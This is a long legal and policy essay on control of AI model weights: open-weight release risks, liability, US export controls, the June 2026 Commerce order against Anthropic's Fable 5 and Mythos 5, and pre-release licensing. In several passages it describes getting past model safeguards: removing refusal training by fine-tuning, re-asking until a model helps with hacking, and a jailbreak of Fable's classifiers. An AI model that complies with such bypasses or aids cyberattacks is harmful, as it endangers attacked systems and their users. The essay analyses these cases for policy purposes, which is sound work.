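Publishing the weights also weakens technical safeguards. AISI points out that monitoring, banning users and screening requests with a separate program all depend on controlling access. The safeguard that remains after a download is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and someone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers had little need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which only occasionally refused a hacking task and complied after they asked again a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

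Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of these problems and says the results show strong safeguards. A more useful test would measure how the model behaves after a hostile user has spent a week fine-tuning it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks American researchers are well placed to develop guardrails that users cannot easily strip out and ways to remove dangerous abilities. If they succeed, the expected harm from publishing weights will fall, and much of the argument against letting owners decide will no longer apply.

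### The case for leaving the choice to owners

The owner usually knows the most about its model. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it and had found, among other things, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. An official deciding who should have the model would have depended on the company for nearly all of this information. Anthropic's discretion also let it use the model for defense at once, without waiting for a legislature to decide which models are dangerous and who counts as a defender.

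Owners who publish provide benefits that no closed service can fully match. AISI, which is hardly complacent about the risks, lists several: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their own tasks, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. Nobel and colleagues add that open weights let start-ups and university laboratories build on models they could never afford to train. (They are less impressed by Meta's generosity, which they describe as a self-interested move to strengthen its position against rivals with closed models.)

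Hedlin argues that if American companies stopped publishing weights, users who want them would download Chinese ones instead, so an American ban would not reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation by much. This is persuasive while Chinese models are about as capable as American ones, but much less so for a model like Mythos, which had no open equivalent in April.

Concern for reputation also restrains developers, since none wants to be known for releasing a tool that shut down a hospital. Axios reported that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. But Meta created this check and can presumably weaken it. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. In October 2026, Meta said that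 Muse Spark Open had met the framework's thresholds. It published detailed results with the weights, but the full evaluation report was still to come, so outsiders who find a problem in that report will be too late to stop the release.

### Making owners pay for harm

The most direct fix is tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Even partial liability could change an owner's decision. In the illustration, the owner of the hacking model gains an extra $50 million by publishing and exposes outsiders to $400 million of expected harm. If the owner expected to pay for more than an eighth of that harm, it would keep the model closed.

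However, the threat of liability works only if the owner can pay. Publishing carries a 2% chance of causing $20 billion in harm, but a company with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion. Its expected liability is therefore at most $20 million, and it still publishes. The threat would work only on a company with more than $2.5 billion to lose, so it would deter Meta but not a start-up.

US law is also a long way from charging even an eighth. Nobel and colleagues list the obstacles:

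- Courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which are what many cyberattacks cause.
- Open licences almost always disclaim liability. (A disclaimer should bind only those who accept the licence, so a hospital that never downloaded the model could still sue.)
- The developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm, and that it had no control over what users did with the weights.
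- Victims often cannot trace an attack to a particular model, let alone to its developer.

They conclude that the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. A company that carefully documents its own safety tests, however, creates evidence that anyone who later sues it can use.

Courts or legislatures could narrow these defences, but tort law makes developers pay for harm without paying them for benefits. If the owner of the coding model had to pay for all $100 million of expected harm, its gain from publishing would fall from $130 million to $30 million. It would keep the model closed, and everyone together would lose $230 million. Small teams would stop publishing first, because they cannot afford to defend even a lawsuit they would win.

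Nobel and colleagues therefore suggest aiming liability at the reckless distribution of unsecured, high-risk components, especially when it causes physical or emotional harm. They also discuss liability for websites that host open models, where misuse was foreseeable and the site could have prevented it. That might help in the first hours after a release, but later the site can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

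### Safe harbours and conditional rights

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Nobel and colleagues propose one for developers who disclose the information outsiders need to audit a model, so that disclosing a model's faults would no longer help the other side in court. A legislature could go further and protect a developer from claims over a published model that had passed an independent test. The test would be of little use unless the testers first removed the model's safeguards, as an attacker would.

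The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Hedlin proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. In the illustration, a payment of just over $60 million would persuade the owner of the medical model to publish. Neither scheme would restrain the owner of the hacking model, because that owner could turn down the protection or the money and publish anyway.

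Exclusive rights could also come with conditions. Trade-secret protection already depends on the owner taking reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A stricter law might let a developer sue distillers only if an outside auditor had approved the security of its weights. This would help prevent theft, because a developer that wants to keep its model closed would pay for better security to get the right to sue. It would not prevent publication, because a developer about to give its weights away has little use for a right to stop others from copying them.

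The condition would prevent publication only if it were a promise not to publish. If the developer made this promise to its investors or to other laboratories, they could release the developer from it whenever they chose. If the developer made the promise to the state, and could not pay to be released, it would have accepted a public-law control.

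## Export controls on weights and the exclusion for published technology

Export control is the closest the United States has come to applying a public-law control to model weights in general. A company may need government permission to send its own weights to a willing foreign customer, but the rules exclude published technology.

### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first checks whether the EAR cover the item. The EAR cover most goods, software and technology that are in the United States or originated there, but not published technology.

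If the EAR cover the item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. BIS created the number 4E091 for model weights, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, points out that an American item that isn't on the list is still subject to rules about who will use it and for what.

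The word "export" covers more than shipping. The definition has long had two parts, which COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) set out for American universities: sending an item out of the country, electronically or otherwise, and releasing technology to a foreign national. The second part applies even if nobody leaves the building. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. (Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons.)

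Whether an export needs a government licence depends on the item's classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most unlisted items can go to most places without one. BIS can also notify a company, in an is-informed letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. For some exports the rules set a presumption of approval or denial, so the applicant knows roughly what its chances are.

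A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty, which can be up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It can also bar the offender from exporting. The maximum prison term is twice that for stealing a trade secret, and it can apply even to the secret's owner.

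### Category 4E091

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the only general export control on weights so far. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

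BIS chose training computation as a proxy for capability because models of a given design generally perform better with more of it. It excluded models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

Sending covered weights to any country required a government licence. For most destinations, BIS would presume denial, reasoning that a single diversion could permanently give a terrorist organisation a model's full abilities. For 18 destinations, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, it would presume approval, and an exemption usually removed the need to apply if the recipient met security conditions. Companies based in those places or in the United States could also keep weights elsewhere, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

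The rule did not control published weights or versions of them that someone had trained a little further. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, judged by the number of operations used in training. A closed model was covered only if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as are needed to train a model that matches the best published one on a range of widely used benchmarks.

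Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. An American closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations stops being controlled that day, though neither its owner nor BIS has acted. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Because open models trail closed ones by only a few months, the control would have covered each closed model only briefly.

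The reasoning is sound for general ability but weaker for particular dangers, because a closed model could score below the best open one on common benchmarks and still be much better at designing pathogens. The threshold could also miss distilled models. BIS counted the operations used in training but not the collection and curation of training data, so a model trained on a controlled model's answers could fall well below 10²⁶ operations.

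BIS gave practical reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now", citing safety researchers and small companies that had built leading translation tools on them. It said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

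Nor did the rule add any restriction on using a model through an online service. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border in that case as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. (The June 2026 order against Anthropic treated that access as an export, on a disputed legal basis.)

### A rule that BIS never enforced

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and a formal repeal would follow.

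The repeal took much longer. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the office found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, found that the Diffusion Rule was still formally in place in mid-2026.

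BIS then issued a new rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) both describe it as the formal repeal. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about chips and servers and does not mention weights. BIS never enforced 4E091, so it never stopped an export, regardless of exactly when it legally ended.

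The owners of the weights could not have waived this control, but the government in effect did so with a press release.

After May 2025, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, exporters still needed government licences to supply advanced chips to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The only remaining controls on weights were the general rules on dangerous users and uses and the government's power to write to a particular company.

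### What counts as published

The exclusion for published technology is much older than 4E091 and doesn't depend on it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. It can still qualify if there is a fee, as long as anyone who wants to pay the fee may do so.

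Excluding published material from export controls is sensible for most technology. Foreign governments can read American journals, so controlling their contents would mainly burden honest scientists. The exclusion also covers the act of publishing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer to a researcher whose results were in a field that required a government licence for exports to every country except Canada. She could send her paper to a foreign publisher without a licence, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Under the current text, authors who intend to publish can similarly send unpublished manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to reviewers abroad.

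The exclusion for published technology fits model weights badly, because someone who downloads weights has a working product, while someone who reads a paper on how to build a centrifuge still has years of engineering to do.

The condition about further dissemination also creates an odd incentive to release weights without restrictions. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (WilmerHale, 2025) notes that whether an open-weight model counts as published depends on its private licence. A ban on military use probably doesn't restrict passing the file on, but a ban on sharing it with certain countries does. An owner who tries to keep the weights from foreign armies may therefore remain subject to the EAR, while one who attaches no conditions is clearly outside them.

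The text also does not specify who must make the technology public. If a thief posts a company's weights and thousands of people copy them, the weights are arguably published under export law at about the time they stop being a trade secret. Neither export controls nor trade secret law would then cover them.

### One model and three ways to share it

Suppose an American company has an unpublished model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and is better than any published model. The company is considering sending the weights to a Brazilian-owned data centre in Brazil, letting a Brazilian engineer on its staff in California access them, and posting them on a public website.

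| | Under 4E091 as BIS wrote it | Without 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Brazil | Government licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No government licence, unless the user or use is restricted or BIS has sent the company a letter |
| Engineer in California | No government licence, because of an exemption for employees of US companies | No government licence, with the same exceptions |
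| Public website | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

In the first case, the American company could use the exemption if it owned the data centre itself and met the security conditions. In the second, if the engineer worked for a Brazilian supplier and was only visiting, giving her the file would be a deemed export that needed a government licence. Her nationality alone would not determine whether a licence was needed. A glance at her colleague's screen would not count as a release unless it revealed the technology.

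None of these distinctions affects the public website. The company may post the file there even though it may not sell it to a foreign customer. Once the company posts the file, anyone abroad can download it, including the Brazilian data centre and the Chinese army.

Few companies would give away a model just to avoid export licensing, because they would lose the income from it. Export controls therefore work fairly well on an owner who wants to restrict access to its model but, like private property rights, they don't restrain one who wants to publish it.

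### Whether BIS could require a government licence to publish

BIS can amend the exclusion, which is part of the regulations. Two kinds of published file already receive special treatment. One is encryption software, which scrambles information so that only the intended reader can recover it.

Until 1996 the government controlled most strong encryption software as a munition. It then moved this software to the Commerce list but kept controlling it even when it was published. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still carried a warning that the reassuring official answers about publication did not apply to encryption software, including source code. In the late 1990s, posting strong encryption source code online counted as an export unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. A programmer who wanted to share such code worldwide generally needed a government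 licence.

US export controls once covered encryption source code in electronic form but exempted the same code in a printed book. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. In 2000, after several lawsuits and years of complaints from the software industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to allow programmers to post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. Today, publishing such code requires at most a notice.

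The encryption rules show that BIS can treat publication as an export that needs a government licence. They are a less reliable guide to whether this would work for weights. A few good programmers anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so the control delayed its spread very little, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips. Exporting weights in a printed book, as was done with encryption code, would also fail, because a model with 500 billion weights would fill 100 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

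The other exception is a closer match for model weights. Files for making a firearm remain under the EAR after someone posts them online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The exception covers files that a machine can turn directly into something dangerous, but not every description of how a gun works. The weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems are arguably such a file. BIS could write a similar exception for models above some measured level of ability.

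The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also act quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relied on a provision of the 2018 Act that lets the bureau change the EAR without advance notice or public comment. Cremean argues that courts generally uphold the agency's export decisions. If BIS used its separate power over emerging technologies, it would have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect development in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Chinese open-weight models make the first and third factors hard to satisfy for an ordinary model, but less so for one with no foreign equivalent.

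BIS therefore probably has the statutory power. The constitutional position is less certain, because it is unclear whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Political will has also been lacking. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, indicated that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models.

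Such a control would work mostly as a general restriction on publication. A company without a government licence would have to keep the weights from the American public too, because a public website cannot reliably serve only Americans, and an American who downloads the file can forward it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that checking every user's identity would destroy open access, while foreign buyers could still get the weights through theft or intermediaries. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home. The article instead proposes assessing each model's risks before release, with independent oversight, and restricting the most dangerous models to vetted researchers. Its objections to blanket controls are reasonable, but stopping a company that disagrees with its assessment would still require a legal power to forbid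 publication. Amending the EAR is one way to create that power.

### Where export controls can still act on open models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint helps containment only if a dangerous user must pass through it and the government can identify that user there.

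Weights are easiest to control before release, when one company holds them. But unless BIS narrows the exclusion, the owner can take them outside the EAR by publishing them. After that, the EAR give BIS little basis to intervene, even against an American website that hosts the file.

Chips are a more durable target for controls, because published weights can't be run without a computer. The November 2026 rule extends the existing controls to computing that foreign companies rent remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a government licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also adds requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk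 that buyers there will pass the chips on.

How well this works depends on how much computing the user needs. An intelligence service that wants to run thousands of copies of a hacking model day and night needs a large data centre, so a shortage of chips would slow it down. A criminal gang can run some strong open models on a couple of desktop computers, so chip rules aimed at large data centres will not affect it.

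Export controls can also restrict expert help. A foreign military that downloads an open model may want American engineers to adapt it, and publishing the weights does not exempt the engineers' unpublished know-how from control. BIS can also forbid Americans to support foreign weapons programmes and certain military-intelligence users, even if nothing they supply is subject to the EAR. These controls restrain companies with lawyers and government contracts, but they matter less where the foreign user has capable engineers of its own, as China does.

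A private improvement to a published model can also remain under control. If an American company downloads open weights, trains them further to find software flaws and keeps the result secret, the new weights are not published. Under 4E091 the control would have applied only if the extra training used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or more than a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. Dangerous fine-tuning can take far less than that, so a future rule would work better if it were based on tests of what the modified model can do.

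Khawam's claim therefore holds best for large, identifiable users and for unpublished models. Chip controls may delay the next foreign open-weight model by making it harder to train, which is the only way any of these rules affect a Chinese developer's decision to publish. The delay is hard to estimate because DeepSeek built strong models with limited computing power, partly through distillation.

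## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing its two newest models, the first time export controls had restricted access to an AI model. Anthropic held the weights and wanted to sell access, and its customers wanted to buy it, but the order overrode their wishes for nearly three weeks. It relied on a legal theory that no court has tested.

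### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5 and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

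At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce regularly sends such letters about chips or chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, in any country, access to either model, including its own foreign employees.

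The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the ban until 30 June, when he withdrew the whole order. Anthropic restored access the next day.

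Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made three commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them: the company would look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The second commitment thus extended to models Anthropic had not yet built, although the order concerned two existing ones. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

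### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The fullest public version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block) that gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. In July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

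Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later gave the same task to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

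Anthropic's account is more detailed than the government's, and outsiders could check much of it, but Anthropic also has the most to lose. The government has published no technical evidence. Still, a harmless demonstration doesn't show how far the method could have gone. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and a technique that worked on one codebase might have worked on a more valuable target. Anthropic says it had set its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the jailbreak got into this safety margin but not beyond it.

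The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, the emergency was probably less grave than Sacks suggested. The jailbreak is also a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which never had Fable's safeguards.

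### The provisions Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had relied on one regulation and one section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a government licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks this risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the order applied to every foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

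The government could defend the order's breadth by pointing to evasion. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through an intermediary in another country, as the distillers did, and Anthropic could not have told the officer from an ordinary customer. This is a fair argument for covering anonymous customers everywhere, but it doesn't explain the ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew.

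50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the next paragraph requires. Kessler told the House in July that there had been no interagency review and that “is-informed” letters don't require one. He may be right about letters under 744.22, but that does not answer the members' question about section 4817.

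It is also somewhat unclear what item the order controlled. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that item. Even the earlier AI Diffusion Rule applied to model weights, not to models.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the statute behind Treasury's sanctions powers bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Those powers otherwise seem a better fit, because Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services.

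### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a paralegal in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a court filing, her prompt goes to a server, which sends back a few paragraphs. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible targets for an export control here: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to bring under the rules because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the server, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not the paralegal. Those employees may include some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

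Model outputs can be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the best case for this view. The rules define technology by its content, so it does not matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. A new answer written for one user isn't "published". The developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and it can face a civil penalty even if the user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers for information about military equipment, without jailbreaks. Each produced information that military export rules would probably cover in at least one category, though nobody tested the answers by building anything.

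Still, a summary of a court filing is not controlled technology under any reading. Only a control on access would stop the paralegal, and that kind of control has the weakest legal basis of the three.

To control access, the government would have to treat it as a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay also compares model access to the sharing of object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat the possibility of distilling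 a model more strictly.

The object-code comparison does not help the paralegal in Toronto, since sending object code out of the country is an export. She has a better argument from BIS advisory opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau's position was that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology.

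The government's best reply relies on the words "controlled technology". If some of Fable's answers would be controlled technology, a foreign user who gets one has received what the old opinions excluded. Anthropic can't reliably classify each answer before sending it, can't verify who is asking, and had just learned of a way past its filters. On this view, requiring a government licence for all access is the only sure way to prevent illegal exports of particular answers. The risk of distillation strengthens the argument, because even harmless answers can be used to distill the model.

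The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning individual outputs. Answers that nobody has asked for yet provide at most potential access. The government's reply would also justify too much, because if the Law Reform Institute is right that every leading American model gives some controlled answers, BIS could close any of them to foreigners on the same reasoning. A court could accept the government's theory for outputs that help with cyberattacks and still reject a ban on using the models to summarise court filings.

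The letter may not have covered remote use. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that the letter defined the restricted act as "sending or taking" the model out of the country, which could mean only a transfer of the model itself. Anthropic assumed that remote use was covered too, as most companies would have with 90 minutes to decide and prison possible for a wilful violation.

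### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The members were mainly worried about chips, because a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American ones could rent time on them in a data centre somewhere else. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls on physical items did not apply to remote access, and his colleague Bill Huizenga argued that China should not be able to rent what it cannot buy. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains their speeches and the text of the bill. The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from anywhere other than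 the item's physical location, if the secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

IAPS thinks this is broad enough to cover software services, and therefore access to AI models. The Senate's narrower version, S. 3519, covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. If Congress passed that version, BIS would still have no clear power over a foreigner's conversation with Fable.

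The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS issued its November rule on rented chips without waiting for the bill. Because that rule controls the supply of chips to data centres, BIS did not have to decide whether remote use is itself an export.

Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have the power. One chamber's vote is only modest evidence of what an existing statute means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. The bureau's own advisory opinions, which were still on its website when the order went out, are better evidence that it lacked the power.

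### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a litigation-software start-up with employees in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it says was integral to its platform, and argues that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. The company also argues that the models and their answers are informational materials. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

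A week later there was no order left to vacate. No ruling in the case has been reported since. The government can argue that the dispute is over, although courts sometimes continue with a case when the defendant is free to do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. Legion's contract was no help in the meantime, because Anthropic could not waive the order. (Whether the government owes anyone for lost sales is a separate constitutional question.)

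### Speed and arbitrariness

An ordinary regulation takes months to write. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, attackers could have used Fable throughout those months, and an is-informed letter was one of the few tools that could stop them the same evening. The government can also reverse an unnecessary shutdown, as it did here, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or take back what a distiller has already collected. That difference is a good reason to let officials act before they explain their decision, provided they explain it afterward.

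Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that same month that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives this as one reason why a legal challenge by the company might fail. But Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic objected in June that the government had not followed a transparent statutory process.

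No published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review framework, but Forecast International thought officials had almost certainly not finished the benchmarks for deciding which models it covered. The four House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

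Without a standard, it was also hard to rule out a grudge as the motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A California judge called the label unlawful retaliation in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The government did have concerns about other developers, since it asked OpenAI that June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. Kessler later told Congress that companies which ignored the voluntary framework now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

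The shutdown itself harmed security, because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. Some European lawmakers were already calling the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

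The order could take effect within hours only because Anthropic ran both models as closed services. If the company had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it could not have disabled downloaded copies after receiving the letter on 12 June.

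## Government licences and review before release

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after its public release. Under a licensing system, Anthropic would have needed government permission before releasing it. Congress has never created such a system for AI models. Instead, the United States has a voluntary review, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The review excludes open-weight models.

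### How a licensing system would work

A law that requires a government licence to release a model has to define which models need one. It could set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Developers can calculate that number in advance. A threshold based on measured ability would be less likely to miss distilled models, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

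The developer must then show that release is safe enough. Just Security compares this with the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A drug trial tests the same compound that patients will later take, whereas a model behaves differently when someone fine-tunes it, gives it hostile prompts or connects it to other systems. Experts also still dispute many of the tests for harm. A regulator would therefore want access to the model itself as well as the developer's test results.

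The regulator could refuse a release, approve it, or approve it with conditions. For example, it might let a developer sell access to vetted hospitals and banks for three months, provided the developer keeps logs and does not publish the weights. If the regulator refuses, the developer needs written reasons and a court that can review them. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should also include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

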